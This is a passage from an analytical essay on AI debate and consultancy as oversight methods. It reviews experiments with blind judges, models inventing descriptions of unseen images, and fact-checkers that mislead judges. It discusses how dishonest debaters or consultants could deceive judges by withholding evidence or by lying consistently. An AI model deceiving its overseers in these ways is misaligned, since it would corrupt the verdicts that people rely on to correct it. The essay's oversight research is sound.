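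Unlike a judge who hears from a single consultant, a debate judge hears both sides, can compare them directly, and sees each debater respond to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences by adding two forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's case.

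| Protocol | What the judge gains over the previous row | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | – | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for the other answer | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Debaters who trained against an opponent and can reply | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounts for seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate. The other two points combine the effects of the replies and of the better habits that debaters learned in training, so the replies may have contributed nothing. A further experiment supports this, since debates with one turn, in which nobody could respond, led to verdicts just as accurate as debates with two.

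Other results with model judges are consistent with this. Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments, yet the judge still did better with the debaters than without them. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo as the judge was most accurate after only one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, got significantly worse as debates got longer.

All of these models date from 2023 and 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* has newer results from programming and logic problems, including some with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference there either, and a single critique of the proposed answer provided most of the benefit. But those judges could see the whole problem, so they had less need for someone to point out what a quote leaves out.

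This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies mostly on refutation. In these experiments, the judge seems to benefit mainly from seeing two competing selections of evidence. The debaters may have refuted badly. Arnesen and colleagues used a small model, and in their transcripts the debaters often just accuse their opponent of misinterpreting a quote. Another possible reason is that the judge could not tell a good reply from a bad one.

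Replies may well matter more to human judges. Nobody has run double consultancy with people, but the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected contain much more direct disagreement than those with GPT-4. Judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments at 2.5 out of 5 for people and 1.6 for GPT-4. Even the human score is fairly low, so these experiments have hardly tested how much skilled refutation could help a judge who cannot read the text.

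### How fair is the comparison with a consultant?

Most of the evidence for debate comes from experiments where it beat consultancy, so the strength of that evidence depends on how good consultancy is. Double consultancy came within two points of debate, which shows that single consultancy does worse mainly because the judge hears only one side. An overseer could just as easily ask the model to argue both sides.

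The experimenters also force consultants to defend answers they might not choose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* instead lets the consultant argue for its own answer. Debate still did better than consultancy for three of five pairs of models, again on problems the judge could see.

The even odds of a wrong answer matter most. Michael and colleagues chose them to represent the worst case of training a model to please people who cannot check its answers. This choice makes debate and consultancy comparable, but it also determines how much a judge can gain from being suspicious.

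Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Overall accuracy with consultants was 74%, so if correct and wrong answers were equally common, judges must have accepted about 88% of the correct ones. Suppose the same judges, behaving the same way, assess 100 answers from an assistant, 10 of which are wrong, and that with debate they are 84% accurate on both correct and wrong answers.

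| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Debate | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Believe everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The ten-point advantage of debate has disappeared, and a judge who always believes the assistant makes the fewest mistakes. In practice, judges who knew how reliable the assistant was would need stronger evidence before rejecting an answer, and would do better than this with either method. Debate still catches the most wrong answers, so it may be more valuable than its total number of mistakes indicates if one accepted error can do serious harm. But how much an overseer would gain from a debate depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and a comparison at even odds doesn't measure either.

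## Can a judge that sees no images supervise models that do?

Debaters can't quote from a picture as they can from a story. In 2018, Irving and colleagues let them reveal single pixels instead. Their game uses MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters see a picture and argue for different digits. They take turns revealing a pixel that contains ink, until the judge has seen four or six of the picture's 784 pixels.

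The judge is an image classifier that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand to recognize digits from a few inked pixels picked at random. It scores each of the ten digits, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins. In a harder version, the dishonest debater doesn't have to name a digit and wins if any wrong digit scores highest.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, lie not named | Debate, lie named in advance |
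|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the judge compares only two digits at a time, but the dishonest debater tries all nine wrong digits on each picture, and the judge counts as right only if every one of them fails. If the debaters revealed the same pixels in all nine games, this would be as hard as picking the right digit out of ten. Naming the lie helps because the honest debater can then choose pixels that rule out one wrong digit at a time, so it can show that a 4 isn't a 9 without also having to rule out a 7.

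Before each move, these debaters try out 10,000 continuations on the judge itself, which nobody could do with a person. The lies that succeed are mostly claims that a digit is an 8 or a 9, and a 5 is especially easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters may reveal only inked pixels. A 5 lacks part of an 8, but the honest debater can't show the judge the blank space where that part would be. Similarly, a debater limited to quotes can't show the judge that something is missing from a text.

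The judge sees less than 1% of the picture. A dishonest debater can choose misleading pixels to show it, but they must be real pixels from the picture.

### How much can selected evidence prove?

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) proves a lower limit on how informative such selected evidence is. The judge, Arthur, is a classifier that sees only a small part of each picture. A helper, Merlin, picks a part meant to lead Arthur to the right class, and an adversary, Morgana, picks one meant to lead him to a wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who picked the part and may decline to answer.

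Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands all contain both sea and sky. If Merlin always picks sea for a boat and sky for an island, Arthur will be right every time, although neither sea nor sky is evidence of either. Morgana breaks the code by picking the sky in a picture of a boat. Arthur then has to stop relying on sea and sky, and Merlin has to show part of the boat.

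Such a code appeared when Wäldchen and colleagues trained Arthur to accept only men, based on one fact about each person from census data, and penalized Merlin for revealing the person's sex. Merlin learned to show education for men and working hours for women. When the training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin either revealed the person's sex despite the penalty or hid it and left Arthur 45% accurate.

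The proof concerns the precision of Merlin's evidence, meaning the chance that another picture containing the same part belongs to the same class. Let ε<sub>c</sub> be how often Arthur fails to name the right class with Merlin's help, and ε<sub>s</sub> how often Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong one, each measured on whichever class is worse. If both classes are equally common,

$$\text{precision} \;\ge\; 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{k\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+k\,\varepsilon_s}$$

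If Merlin fails 5% of the time, Morgana succeeds 2% of the time and *k* is 1, the average precision is at least 93%. If *k* is 10, the guarantee drops to 78%.

Two things make *k* large. The first is a Morgana that is worse than Merlin at finding usable parts, because Arthur then looks harder to fool than it is. An auditor would therefore want a Morgana at least as powerful as Merlin. The second is an imbalance in the data. Some uninformative parts may be spread over many pictures in one class but crowded into a few pictures in the other. Morgana can exploit them only in those few pictures, so the failure is hard to detect. Nobody can yet measure this imbalance for realistic data, so Wäldchen and colleagues have to assume that it is small.

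In tests on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 2 and 4, the measured precision never fell below the bound. However, when Arthur saw very few pixels, which is usually a blind judge's position, the bound was far below the measured precision and guaranteed little.

Arthur has an easier job than a debate judge, who normally has to choose a side. Wäldchen and colleagues note that the 2018 debate proposal has no such bound. Their bound also requires every part Arthur sees to come from the actual picture.

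### Debates with descriptions instead of pixels

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave up that requirement. Their debaters are four vision-language models, which take both images and text as input: Molmo-O, Molmo-D, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. Each has about 7 billion parameters. The judge is a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. (Kenton and colleagues had already used questions about images, but their judge could see them.)

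The questions come from three collections. MME has yes-or-no questions, such as whether a blue umbrella is under a black one. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about figures, and MMMU tests college-level knowledge. Two models debate a question only if they gave different answers to it, and each defends its own. Neither model is assigned a wrong answer, though both may be wrong on a multiple-choice question.

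Each debater describes the image for the judge. In the first round, each debater lists its observations and argues from them, and in the second it responds to the other side. The judge rates every observation from 1 to 3 for relevance, acceptability and credibility, then keeps those with top marks and checks them against the same debater's description. In consultancy, as in debate, the model defends its own answer.

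The table shows accuracy on the questions over which each model disagreed with another:

| Model | Model alone | Judge, with this model as consultant | Judge, in debates with this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

Choosing between the two debaters at random would have been right about 42% of the time, so the judge clearly did better than chance. The gain of almost 29 points for Molmo-O is less impressive than it looks because Molmo-O was the weakest of the four models, and a judge could improve on it just by siding with its opponents.

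Qwen2.5-VL provides the harder test. On questions where it disagreed with its opponent, always believing it would have given 55.0% accuracy, and the debates gave 60.5%. The opponent contributed little, since the judge reached 59.9% with Qwen2.5-VL alone as consultant. Qwen2.5-VL disagreed with any given opponent on only about 37% of questions, so the 5.5-point gain amounts to about two points over all questions.

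Debate could do harm when one debater was much better than the other. The overall scores of Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL on MME imply that Qwen2.5-VL was right on about 73% of the 670 questions on which they disagreed. Adhikari and Lapata report that accuracy got worse for this pair under both debate and consultancy. An overseer who knew which model was better should have skipped the debate, but one without an answer key may not know.

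### Did the right debaters win?

Adhikari and Lapata also compare how often each model convinced the judge with how often it was right. They call a model "deceptive" if it convinces the judge more often than it is right, although none of these models was told to deceive anyone. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL was deceptive in this sense. In debate, win rates were close to the models' accuracy. They also generally rose with accuracy, except for LLaVA-OneVision, which won less often on the collections where it was more accurate.

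Part of this difference follows from the rules. A judge can believe every consultant, but at most one side can win a debate, so the debaters' win rates cannot average more than 50%. A win rate that matches how often a model is right also doesn't show that the judge sided with the model when it was right. A model that is right half the time and wins half the time could win only when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy is therefore the better measure.

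The debates that Adhikari and Lapata print suggest how the judge could tell the sides apart, and how it could fail to. In one, the two Molmo models discuss a U.S. map of hospital beds by state. One model says in the first round that Georgia is darker than New Jersey, and in the second that New Jersey is darker. The other makes the same two claims in the opposite order. Both keep their original answers. A careful reader can see that neither model is reliable, but can't tell from the debate which state is darker.

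In another example, the question is whether there are fewer grey cars than small metallic minivans. One debater counts two grey cars and one minivan, and concludes that two is less than one. A judge can reject that argument without seeing the image. The judge did reject it, but mainly because the debater's description of the image mentioned only clouds and sky. The judge's printed reasoning doesn't address the arithmetic.

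These debaters defended the answers they believed were correct and made clumsy mistakes, so the judge could learn something by checking their consistency. If they had cared only about winning, the judge could have learned nothing from claims it couldn't check. The experiment tests whether a blind judge can resolve honest disagreements, but not how it would handle a debater that had learned to lie consistently.

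### Training models on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata then used the verdicts as training data. They told the judge model to turn each verdict into a short explanation, writing as if it could see the image and not mentioning the debaters. For the umbrella question, the model wrote that the black umbrella is at the front of a boat and partly hides the blue one. They fine-tuned four vision-language models on these explanations and always tested them on a collection they had left out of the training.

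| Fine-tuned model | Before | On consultancy verdicts | On debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 56.0% | 50.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.4% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.1% | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73.0% | 75.2% | 77.2% |

The explanations also helped LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which had not taken part in the debates. Debate did better than consultancy with half as many training examples. But for the three stronger models, the advantage was between 0.6 and 2 points, and most of their improvement came with either method. These figures are for all questions combined, 63% of which are yes-or-no questions from MME. On MathVista, Qwen2-VL fell from 56.7% to 53.0% after training on debates.

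It is unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from debate. A larger model that is good at reasoning wrote the explanations, and smaller models often improve by imitating such a model. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning the same models on reasoning that the judge wrote without reading any debate. Adhikari and Lapata don't report such a test.

### Was the judge weaker than the debaters?

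In their preprint, Adhikari and Lapata presented debate as a way for weaker models to supervise stronger ones. In the abstract of the published version, they instead used the more accurate terms "blind" and "sighted", but they still called the judges weaker in the paper's conclusion.

The judge cannot see images, but it has more than four times as many parameters as any debater and specializes in reasoning. On a question that depends mostly on knowledge rather than on the image, it may be the most capable of the three models. It can also choose an answer that neither debater defended.

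Adhikari and Lapata reproduce an MMMU question, with its picture, about how many molecules of the sweetener saccharin can be made from 30 carbon, 25 hydrogen, 12 oxygen, 8 sulphur and 14 nitrogen atoms. Anyone who knows that a saccharin molecule has seven carbon, five hydrogen and three oxygen atoms, and one each of sulphur and nitrogen, can work out without the picture that the oxygen runs out after four molecules. A large language model may well have learned this formula, and would then answer correctly whatever the debaters wrote.

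A naive baseline for the judge would show how often this happens, but the published version doesn't report one. The omission matters most for MMMU, where all four debaters scored below 50% and Adhikari and Lapata think the judge added significant value. The debate may have helped the judge do so, or the judge may have solved the questions itself.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how many such questions exist. In it, three leading models were given the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro without the images. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU whose makers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

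| Model | Correct without the image | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 772 | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 829 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 | 50% |

Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. If the models answered some questions without guessing and guessed at random on the rest, they answered between 26% and 33% without guessing. For 75% of the questions, at least one of the three models was right, but that figure exaggerates the problem, because three models guessing independently would reach 58%.

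These models are larger and newer than the judge in the debate experiment, and some may have been trained on the questions, so the judge could probably answer fewer questions on its own. But the experiment used the original MMMU, which still contains the questions that MMMU-Pro leaves out. The share this judge could answer on its own is unknown, but it could easily be large enough to account for a gain of five points.

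A naive baseline for images may underestimate how much the text reveals about the answer if the judge is told that the image is missing and asked to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues gave it those instructions than when they left the image out without comment.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's description of an image it was never given. They wrote 200 questions about images, covering subjects from X-rays to street scenes, and gave them to models without the images. On average, the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most did so at least 90% of the time. The details included licence plates and expiry dates, and when the models described medical images, they reported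 disease more often than health.

A judge that reads only text may not notice when a model describes an image it has not seen. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat both the leading models and the average radiologist, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model exploited patterns in the questions, so the result is little evidence of diagnostic skill, but it shows that a model can write a convincing account of an X-ray without seeing it.

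A judge that cannot see an image has trouble rating descriptions of it, because an invented description can be as detailed as a true one. Adhikari and Lapata instruct their judge to give more credit for more detail and tell it that debaters can use only what they observe, but nothing enforces that restriction. They warn that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description could lead the judge to a false conclusion.

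The debaters in their experiment did have the images, but a model can have an image and make little use of it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that in this case nobody can identify a mirage from the answer alone. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, offer indirect evidence about two of the debaters. They removed fine detail from the models' internal representations of the image and, separately, of the text after it, and measured the loss of accuracy on six visual perception tasks. Removing the visual detail lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 1.4 points and LLaVA-OneVision's by 5.2, while removing the textual detail lowered them by 27.2 and 25.8.

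Part of that gap is unavoidable because the text contains the question and the answer options. The models also kept a coarse version of the image, and may have already used the finer details before Paruchuri and colleagues removed them. The result is a reason to test whether a sighted debater is using the image, but it doesn't prove that the debater ignores it.

Training can make models less likely to answer a question when its image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) paired each question with the correct image, a blank one and two wrong ones, and trained models to answer only when the image was correct. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of answers to blank or wrong images were mirages before training, and 3% to 18% were afterwards. The training also made the models sometimes refuse to answer when the image was correct. Across four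 training runs of one model, this happened in 3.5% to 25% of cases.

Ahmed and colleagues counted mirages mainly with a judge that read a caption of the image the model had actually received. A text-only judge agreed with it about the effects of the training. This is encouraging, but the text-only judge had a much easier job than a debate judge would. The experimenters knew which images were blank or wrong, so any confident answer to the original question revealed a mirage. A debate judge doesn't know whether a debater's image supports its answer. It can notice when a debater admits that the image is blank, but it can't recognize a false description if the debater admits nothing.

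The most promising check doesn't require the judge to see any images. An overseer who controls what the debaters receive can ask a debater the same question again without the image, or with a different one. If the description hardly changes, it doesn't depend on the image. Asadi and colleagues recommend such comparisons, and report that one eliminated mirages from a system for reading heart scans while preserving its diagnostic accuracy. This kind of comparison would not catch a debater that uses the image but lies about what it shows.

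### What could take the place of quotes?

The debate about the hospital map depended on which of two states was darker. A program that returned the colour of one point in each state would have settled that, even for a judge that reads only text. A verified quote does the same in a debate about a story, by giving the judge a small fact that neither debater can alter.

Irving and colleagues designed a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say what they like and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the picture, but each may reveal only one pixel. Suppose the honest debater says that a small rectangle is centred on the cat's green eye. The opponent answers that the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater then draws a narrow rectangle there and replies that if the green were grass, it would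 also appear at the top or bottom of that rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals.

One pixel is enough because either debater can use it to expose a false claim about a colour. A debater who doesn't challenge such a claim in effect accepts it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left a proper experiment for later.

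A human judge would learn much more from a crop, meaning a small piece of the image, than from a pixel. But like a short quote, a crop can mislead by leaving out what is next to it. A text-only model can't look at a crop, so another model would have to describe it. That model should belong to neither debater and shouldn't know what they are arguing about. It would also need testing with blank crops, since it too might describe things that aren't there.

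Pointing is easier, and the Molmo models can already do it. An object's coordinates are still only a claim, but a precise one that the opponent can accept or dispute. If both debaters agree on where the two umbrellas are, the judge can work out which is lower without seeing the image. If they disagree, they have at least narrowed the dispute to a location that a tool could check.

Suitable tools might read printed text, measure a distance or count objects of a given kind. They give the same reading whichever debater asks, but they also make mistakes, which a dishonest debater would try to exploit. That would be harder if the opponent could request a second reading, from a slightly different place in the image or with another tool.

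Whatever replaces quotes must also let the honest debater show that something is missing. In the MNIST game, a judge that saw only true pixels still mistook a 5 for an 8 because the rules did not let the debaters reveal blank pixels.

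## What leads a blind judge to the wrong answer?

In debates about stories, unlike in the MNIST game, the honest debater could often have shown the judge the decisive evidence but didn't. Michael and colleagues, and later Khan and colleagues, reviewed the sessions in which a human judge had chosen wrongly and noted the causes. The debaters and consultants were people in the first study and language models in the second. The columns show percentages of wrong verdicts, and they add up to more than 100 because a wrong verdict can have several causes.

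| Cause | People: debate | People: consultancy | Models: debate | Models: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52 | – | 74 |
| Honest side used its evidence poorly | 46 | 20 | 67 | 13 |
| Judge missed or misread a clear argument | 38 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| Judge followed a false intuition | 29 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25 | 8 | – | – |
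| Honest debater did not answer the opponent | 21 | 0 | 26 | – |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotes | – | – | 26 | 5 |
| Question was flawed | 13 | 4 | – | – |

The first two columns are based on few cases. The reported accuracies imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, so each wrong verdict accounts for about four percentage points in its column. Khan and colleagues had 161 wrong verdicts in all.

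Judges missed a clear argument and reached the wrong verdict at almost the same rate in human debates (9 of 154) and consultancies (5 of 96). These cases make up 38% of wrong verdicts in debates and 20% in consultancies because debates had fewer mistakes of other kinds. The higher percentage therefore doesn't show that judges paid less attention in debates.

### Evidence that never reaches the judge

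In 13 of the 96 human consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant and chose wrongly. If half of the consultants were dishonest, this happened with more than a quarter of the dishonest ones. Khan and colleagues explain that when questions turn up nothing against the consultant's answer, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is honest or is hiding the evidence well. Persistent questioning sometimes worked, but Michael and colleagues expect it to work less often when the source is larger or the expert more skilled.

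An opponent who has read the same source can help the judge avoid the wrong answer, but has to find the right line and quote it. In many of the debates that Khan and colleagues examined, the story contained a line that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved the other side's claim, but the honest debater never used it. Some honest debaters repeated earlier quotes instead of presenting new ones.

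Better debaters should make this mistake less often. Poor use of evidence contributed to 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. If the judge had been right in all 11, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 92%, close to the ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimate for these questions. The 92% figure is optimistic because some of those verdicts had other causes too, and the dishonest debaters would presumably improve as well.

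Michael and colleagues concede that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too early. Such mistakes are much harder to find afterwards than an honest debater's. Anyone with the story can see which line the honest debater should have quoted, but to spot a missed deception, a researcher has to invent it and then guess whether the judge would have believed it. We can therefore learn more from the error table about how honest debaters could improve than about how dishonest ones could.

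Some evidence does not fit into quotes. A debater may know something from a very large number of examples, as an experienced doctor or a native speaker does, and be unable to justify it with a few of them. Michael and colleagues list this as an open problem. They were unlikely to see it in their own study, because short passages could usually settle the questions.

Honest debaters can also lose by getting something wrong. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the judge votes against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because people misread stories, but their judges usually punished an obvious falsehood anyway. Judges then reached the wrong verdict when the honest debater had misread the story, or when the dishonest debater persuaded them that the honest one had lied. At least one debater on the honest side lied on purpose, thinking it would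 help. A harsh penalty for falsehoods works only if honest debaters rarely say anything false.

### Judges who stop too soon or are too sure

In six of the 24 wrong debate verdicts, the judge decided after the opening statements, before either debater could respond to the other. In two more, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could respond to the judge's new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations, or rewarding correct verdicts more. They don't report how many correct verdicts came equally early, so it is hard to tell how much the extra round would improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at three, partly to keep judges from ending debates too early.

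Judges who stop early may be too confident. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Judges who were more than 90% sure were overconfident in every condition that Michael and colleagues tested, with human or AI debaters and with or without an opponent. Below 90%, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, while judges of human consultancies were still overconfident. When verdicts were grouped into ten-point confidence bands, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11 points for human debates and 17 for human consultancies.

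Overconfidence is expensive under their scoring rule. A judge who reports 99% and is right 88% of the time averages

$$0.88\log_2 0.99 + 0.12\log_2 0.01 \approx -0.81$$

before the penalty for extra rounds. The same judge would average −0.53 by reporting 88%. The difference, 0.28, would pay for five more rounds of debate.

This also matters outside the experiment, because an overseer can set doubtful cases aside only if the judge's doubts are reliable. The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues did better. They were underconfident in debates, though they could not report confidence above 95%. Discarding every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Overall accuracy was 88%, so the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time.

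Combining judges' verdicts helped even more. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six verdicts per question and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose to 95–98%. They don't know whether pooling mainly corrected careless judging or made up for weak arguments by the honest debater.

Language models judged their own reliability less well than people did. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts that people had judged with too little confidence. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, yet was still more than 98% confident. It also preferred longer arguments, even when they were worse. Khan and colleagues therefore limited the length of arguments and had the model judge every debate in both orders. Taking a majority vote over several verdicts from the same model raised accuracy by another four percentage points in debate but not at all in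 consultancy, perhaps because the model lacked the same evidence each time it voted.

Model judges also gave some credit to unverified quotes, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. A program could delete unverified quotes before the judge reads them, but that would also remove good evidence with small copying errors, such as the lines about the prison in the debate about Dan and Blote. A safer program would replace near matches with the story's exact wording and delete only quotes that resemble nothing in the story.

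### A fact-checker that made judges worse

In a small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026, judges did worse when they were allowed to check a few claims. That is the opposite of what we would expect if judges go wrong because they can't check claims.

The researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three invented continents, covering their political systems, histories and unresolved problems, so no model could know these places from training. Each of the 106 questions about them required several facts and left some room for interpretation. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened an alliance called the Ossene Compact relative to its rival, the Taran Confederacy. The correct answer was that it had strengthened the Compact, which learned to smelt iron, while the Confederacy lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was that it had weakened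 the Compact, because the Compact lost its supply of tin and had to develop an inferior substitute, while the Confederacy still controlled the mountain passes.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, read the description and debated each question for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, and saw only the debate. The judge could then ask a fact-checker, another copy of the 70B model, whether the description supported a particular claim. The fact-checker was supposed to answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

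| Queries allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

Each figure for up to five queries comes from 318 debates, three per question. For the 70B judge, two queries increased the number of wrong verdicts from 6 to 30, which is too large a change to be due to chance. For the 8B judge, the increase after one query could easily be due to chance, but the increase after two is less likely to be. The perfect result with 20 queries comes from only 39 debates. A judge who errs 5.3% of the time would make no mistakes in 39 debates about 12% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that 20 queries are better than five.

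To find the cause, the researcher read debates that the judge had decided correctly without queries and wrongly with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater, and the fact-checker had rejected it. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 weights of iron "without dispute". The text records the payment but not whether anyone disputed it. The fact-checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed", and the honest debater lost credibility.

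In about 80% of the cases for the 8B judge, the judge asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as support for the debater's whole argument. In the debate about the blockade, for example, a judge could ask whether the Confederacy kept control of the passes. It did, but that does not settle which side came out ahead.

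More information cannot hurt a judge who reasons perfectly, because such a judge would give an unhelpful reply no weight, but these judges gave the replies too much weight. A single check helped with the sales records, where the debate had first narrowed the dispute to one record. Here, the judge chose what to check without the debaters' help, after the debate had ended, and the debaters could not explain what the reply meant.

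The researcher suggests trying a better fact-checker and letting the judge question the debaters. A fact-checker that returned the relevant sentence instead of "no" would have exposed the mistake about the penalty. Requiring the judge to write down, before asking a question, how each possible reply would affect the verdict could help with irrelevant facts. Nobody has tested either change with these debates. The experiment used the same model for the debaters, fact-checker and stronger judge, so other models might give a different result.

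### Why so few lies succeeded without any checks

In the first row of the table, the 70B judge was right 98% of the time. This seems to contradict the theory that a judge who can check nothing should learn nothing from debaters who care only about winning.

But these debaters did not do everything they could to win. In the debate about the blockade, the dishonest debater accepted that the Compact's iron output had overtaken its earlier bronze output, but called this misleading. It also accepted that the Confederacy had lost toll revenue, but called the loss temporary. The judge could therefore rely on both facts without checking them, and only had to weigh them. A debater who cared only about the verdict would have denied both facts and invented figures showing the reverse, and the judge would have had no way to tell which figures were real.

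The researcher had told the debater to argue for the wrong answer as convincingly as possible, but had not trained it to win. The copying argument applies to debaters who have already found their best strategies, and a debater without that training probably hasn't.

The answers themselves may also have revealed which one was correct. In the example, the correct answer gives a year and a percentage, while the wrong one is vague. A judge might learn to prefer the more specific answer without following the argument. The experiment has no naive baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 98% came from the debates.

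### Plausible errors and false alarms

In one example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant answers questions from retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replied that the passages didn't give the cost. A judge shown only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The reply looks like a careful assistant's answer. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

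Checking whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't solve this problem. When Kumar and colleagues added a program that looked for internal contradictions, the judge found only 30% of the known errors, down from 65%, though it also made fewer false accusations. The errors contradicted the source but were consistent with the rest of the answer.

More often, though, the judges without a source objected to correct statements. On one set of news summaries, a judge flagged 93% of the false sentences but also 80% of the true ones. With the original article, it flagged only 31% of the true ones. Giving the judge a passage that belonged to another question was worse than giving it no source, and raised false complaints from about 12 to 21 per correct answer. The 8B judge made a similar mistake when it let an irrelevant fact decide a debate.

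These errors do more damage when another system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had language models revise 1,080 texts in response to a judge's complaints. A program then checked whether the texts met requirements such as a maximum length.

| What the model received before revising | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| Complaints from a judge who had not seen the requirements | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
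| Complaints from a judge who had seen them | 88% |

Before the revision, the texts met 84% of the requirements. The models then revised them in response to complaints from the judge, who did not have the requirements, and fixed 90 violations but introduced 331 new ones. On a smaller set, each further round made the results worse.

This judge was at an unusual disadvantage because it did not know what the user had asked for. When it saw the request but not the detailed requirements, the share of requirements met still fell by eight points. In a test with factual questions, where the judge lacked only the source, its complaints did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise, so the missing source may not have caused the harm.

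Unlike these judges, a debate judge sees quotes and hears objections. But developers would use debate verdicts to train models, which would learn from the wrong verdicts too. The least costly remedy that Kumar and colleagues tested was to number the source's sentences and require the judge to cite one for every complaint. This reduced false complaints from 3.4 to 2.9 per correct answer and hardly affected how many errors the judge found. Debate rules could similarly require the judge to name the quote on which the verdict is based.

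### Knowing the model's answer in advance

Most debate experiments begin with a judge who has no opinion. In practice, an overseer may already know the AI system's answer and know that the system is usually right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first stated their confidence, then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, without using AI, before giving their final confidence. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

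GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, so they would have done slightly better by always believing GPT-4. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had concluded that the answer was correct because they found nothing to contradict it.

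Whether that is a good reason depends on how likely the search was to find a contradiction. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search would expose a wrong answer with probability *q*. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right becomes

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25\,(1-q)}$$

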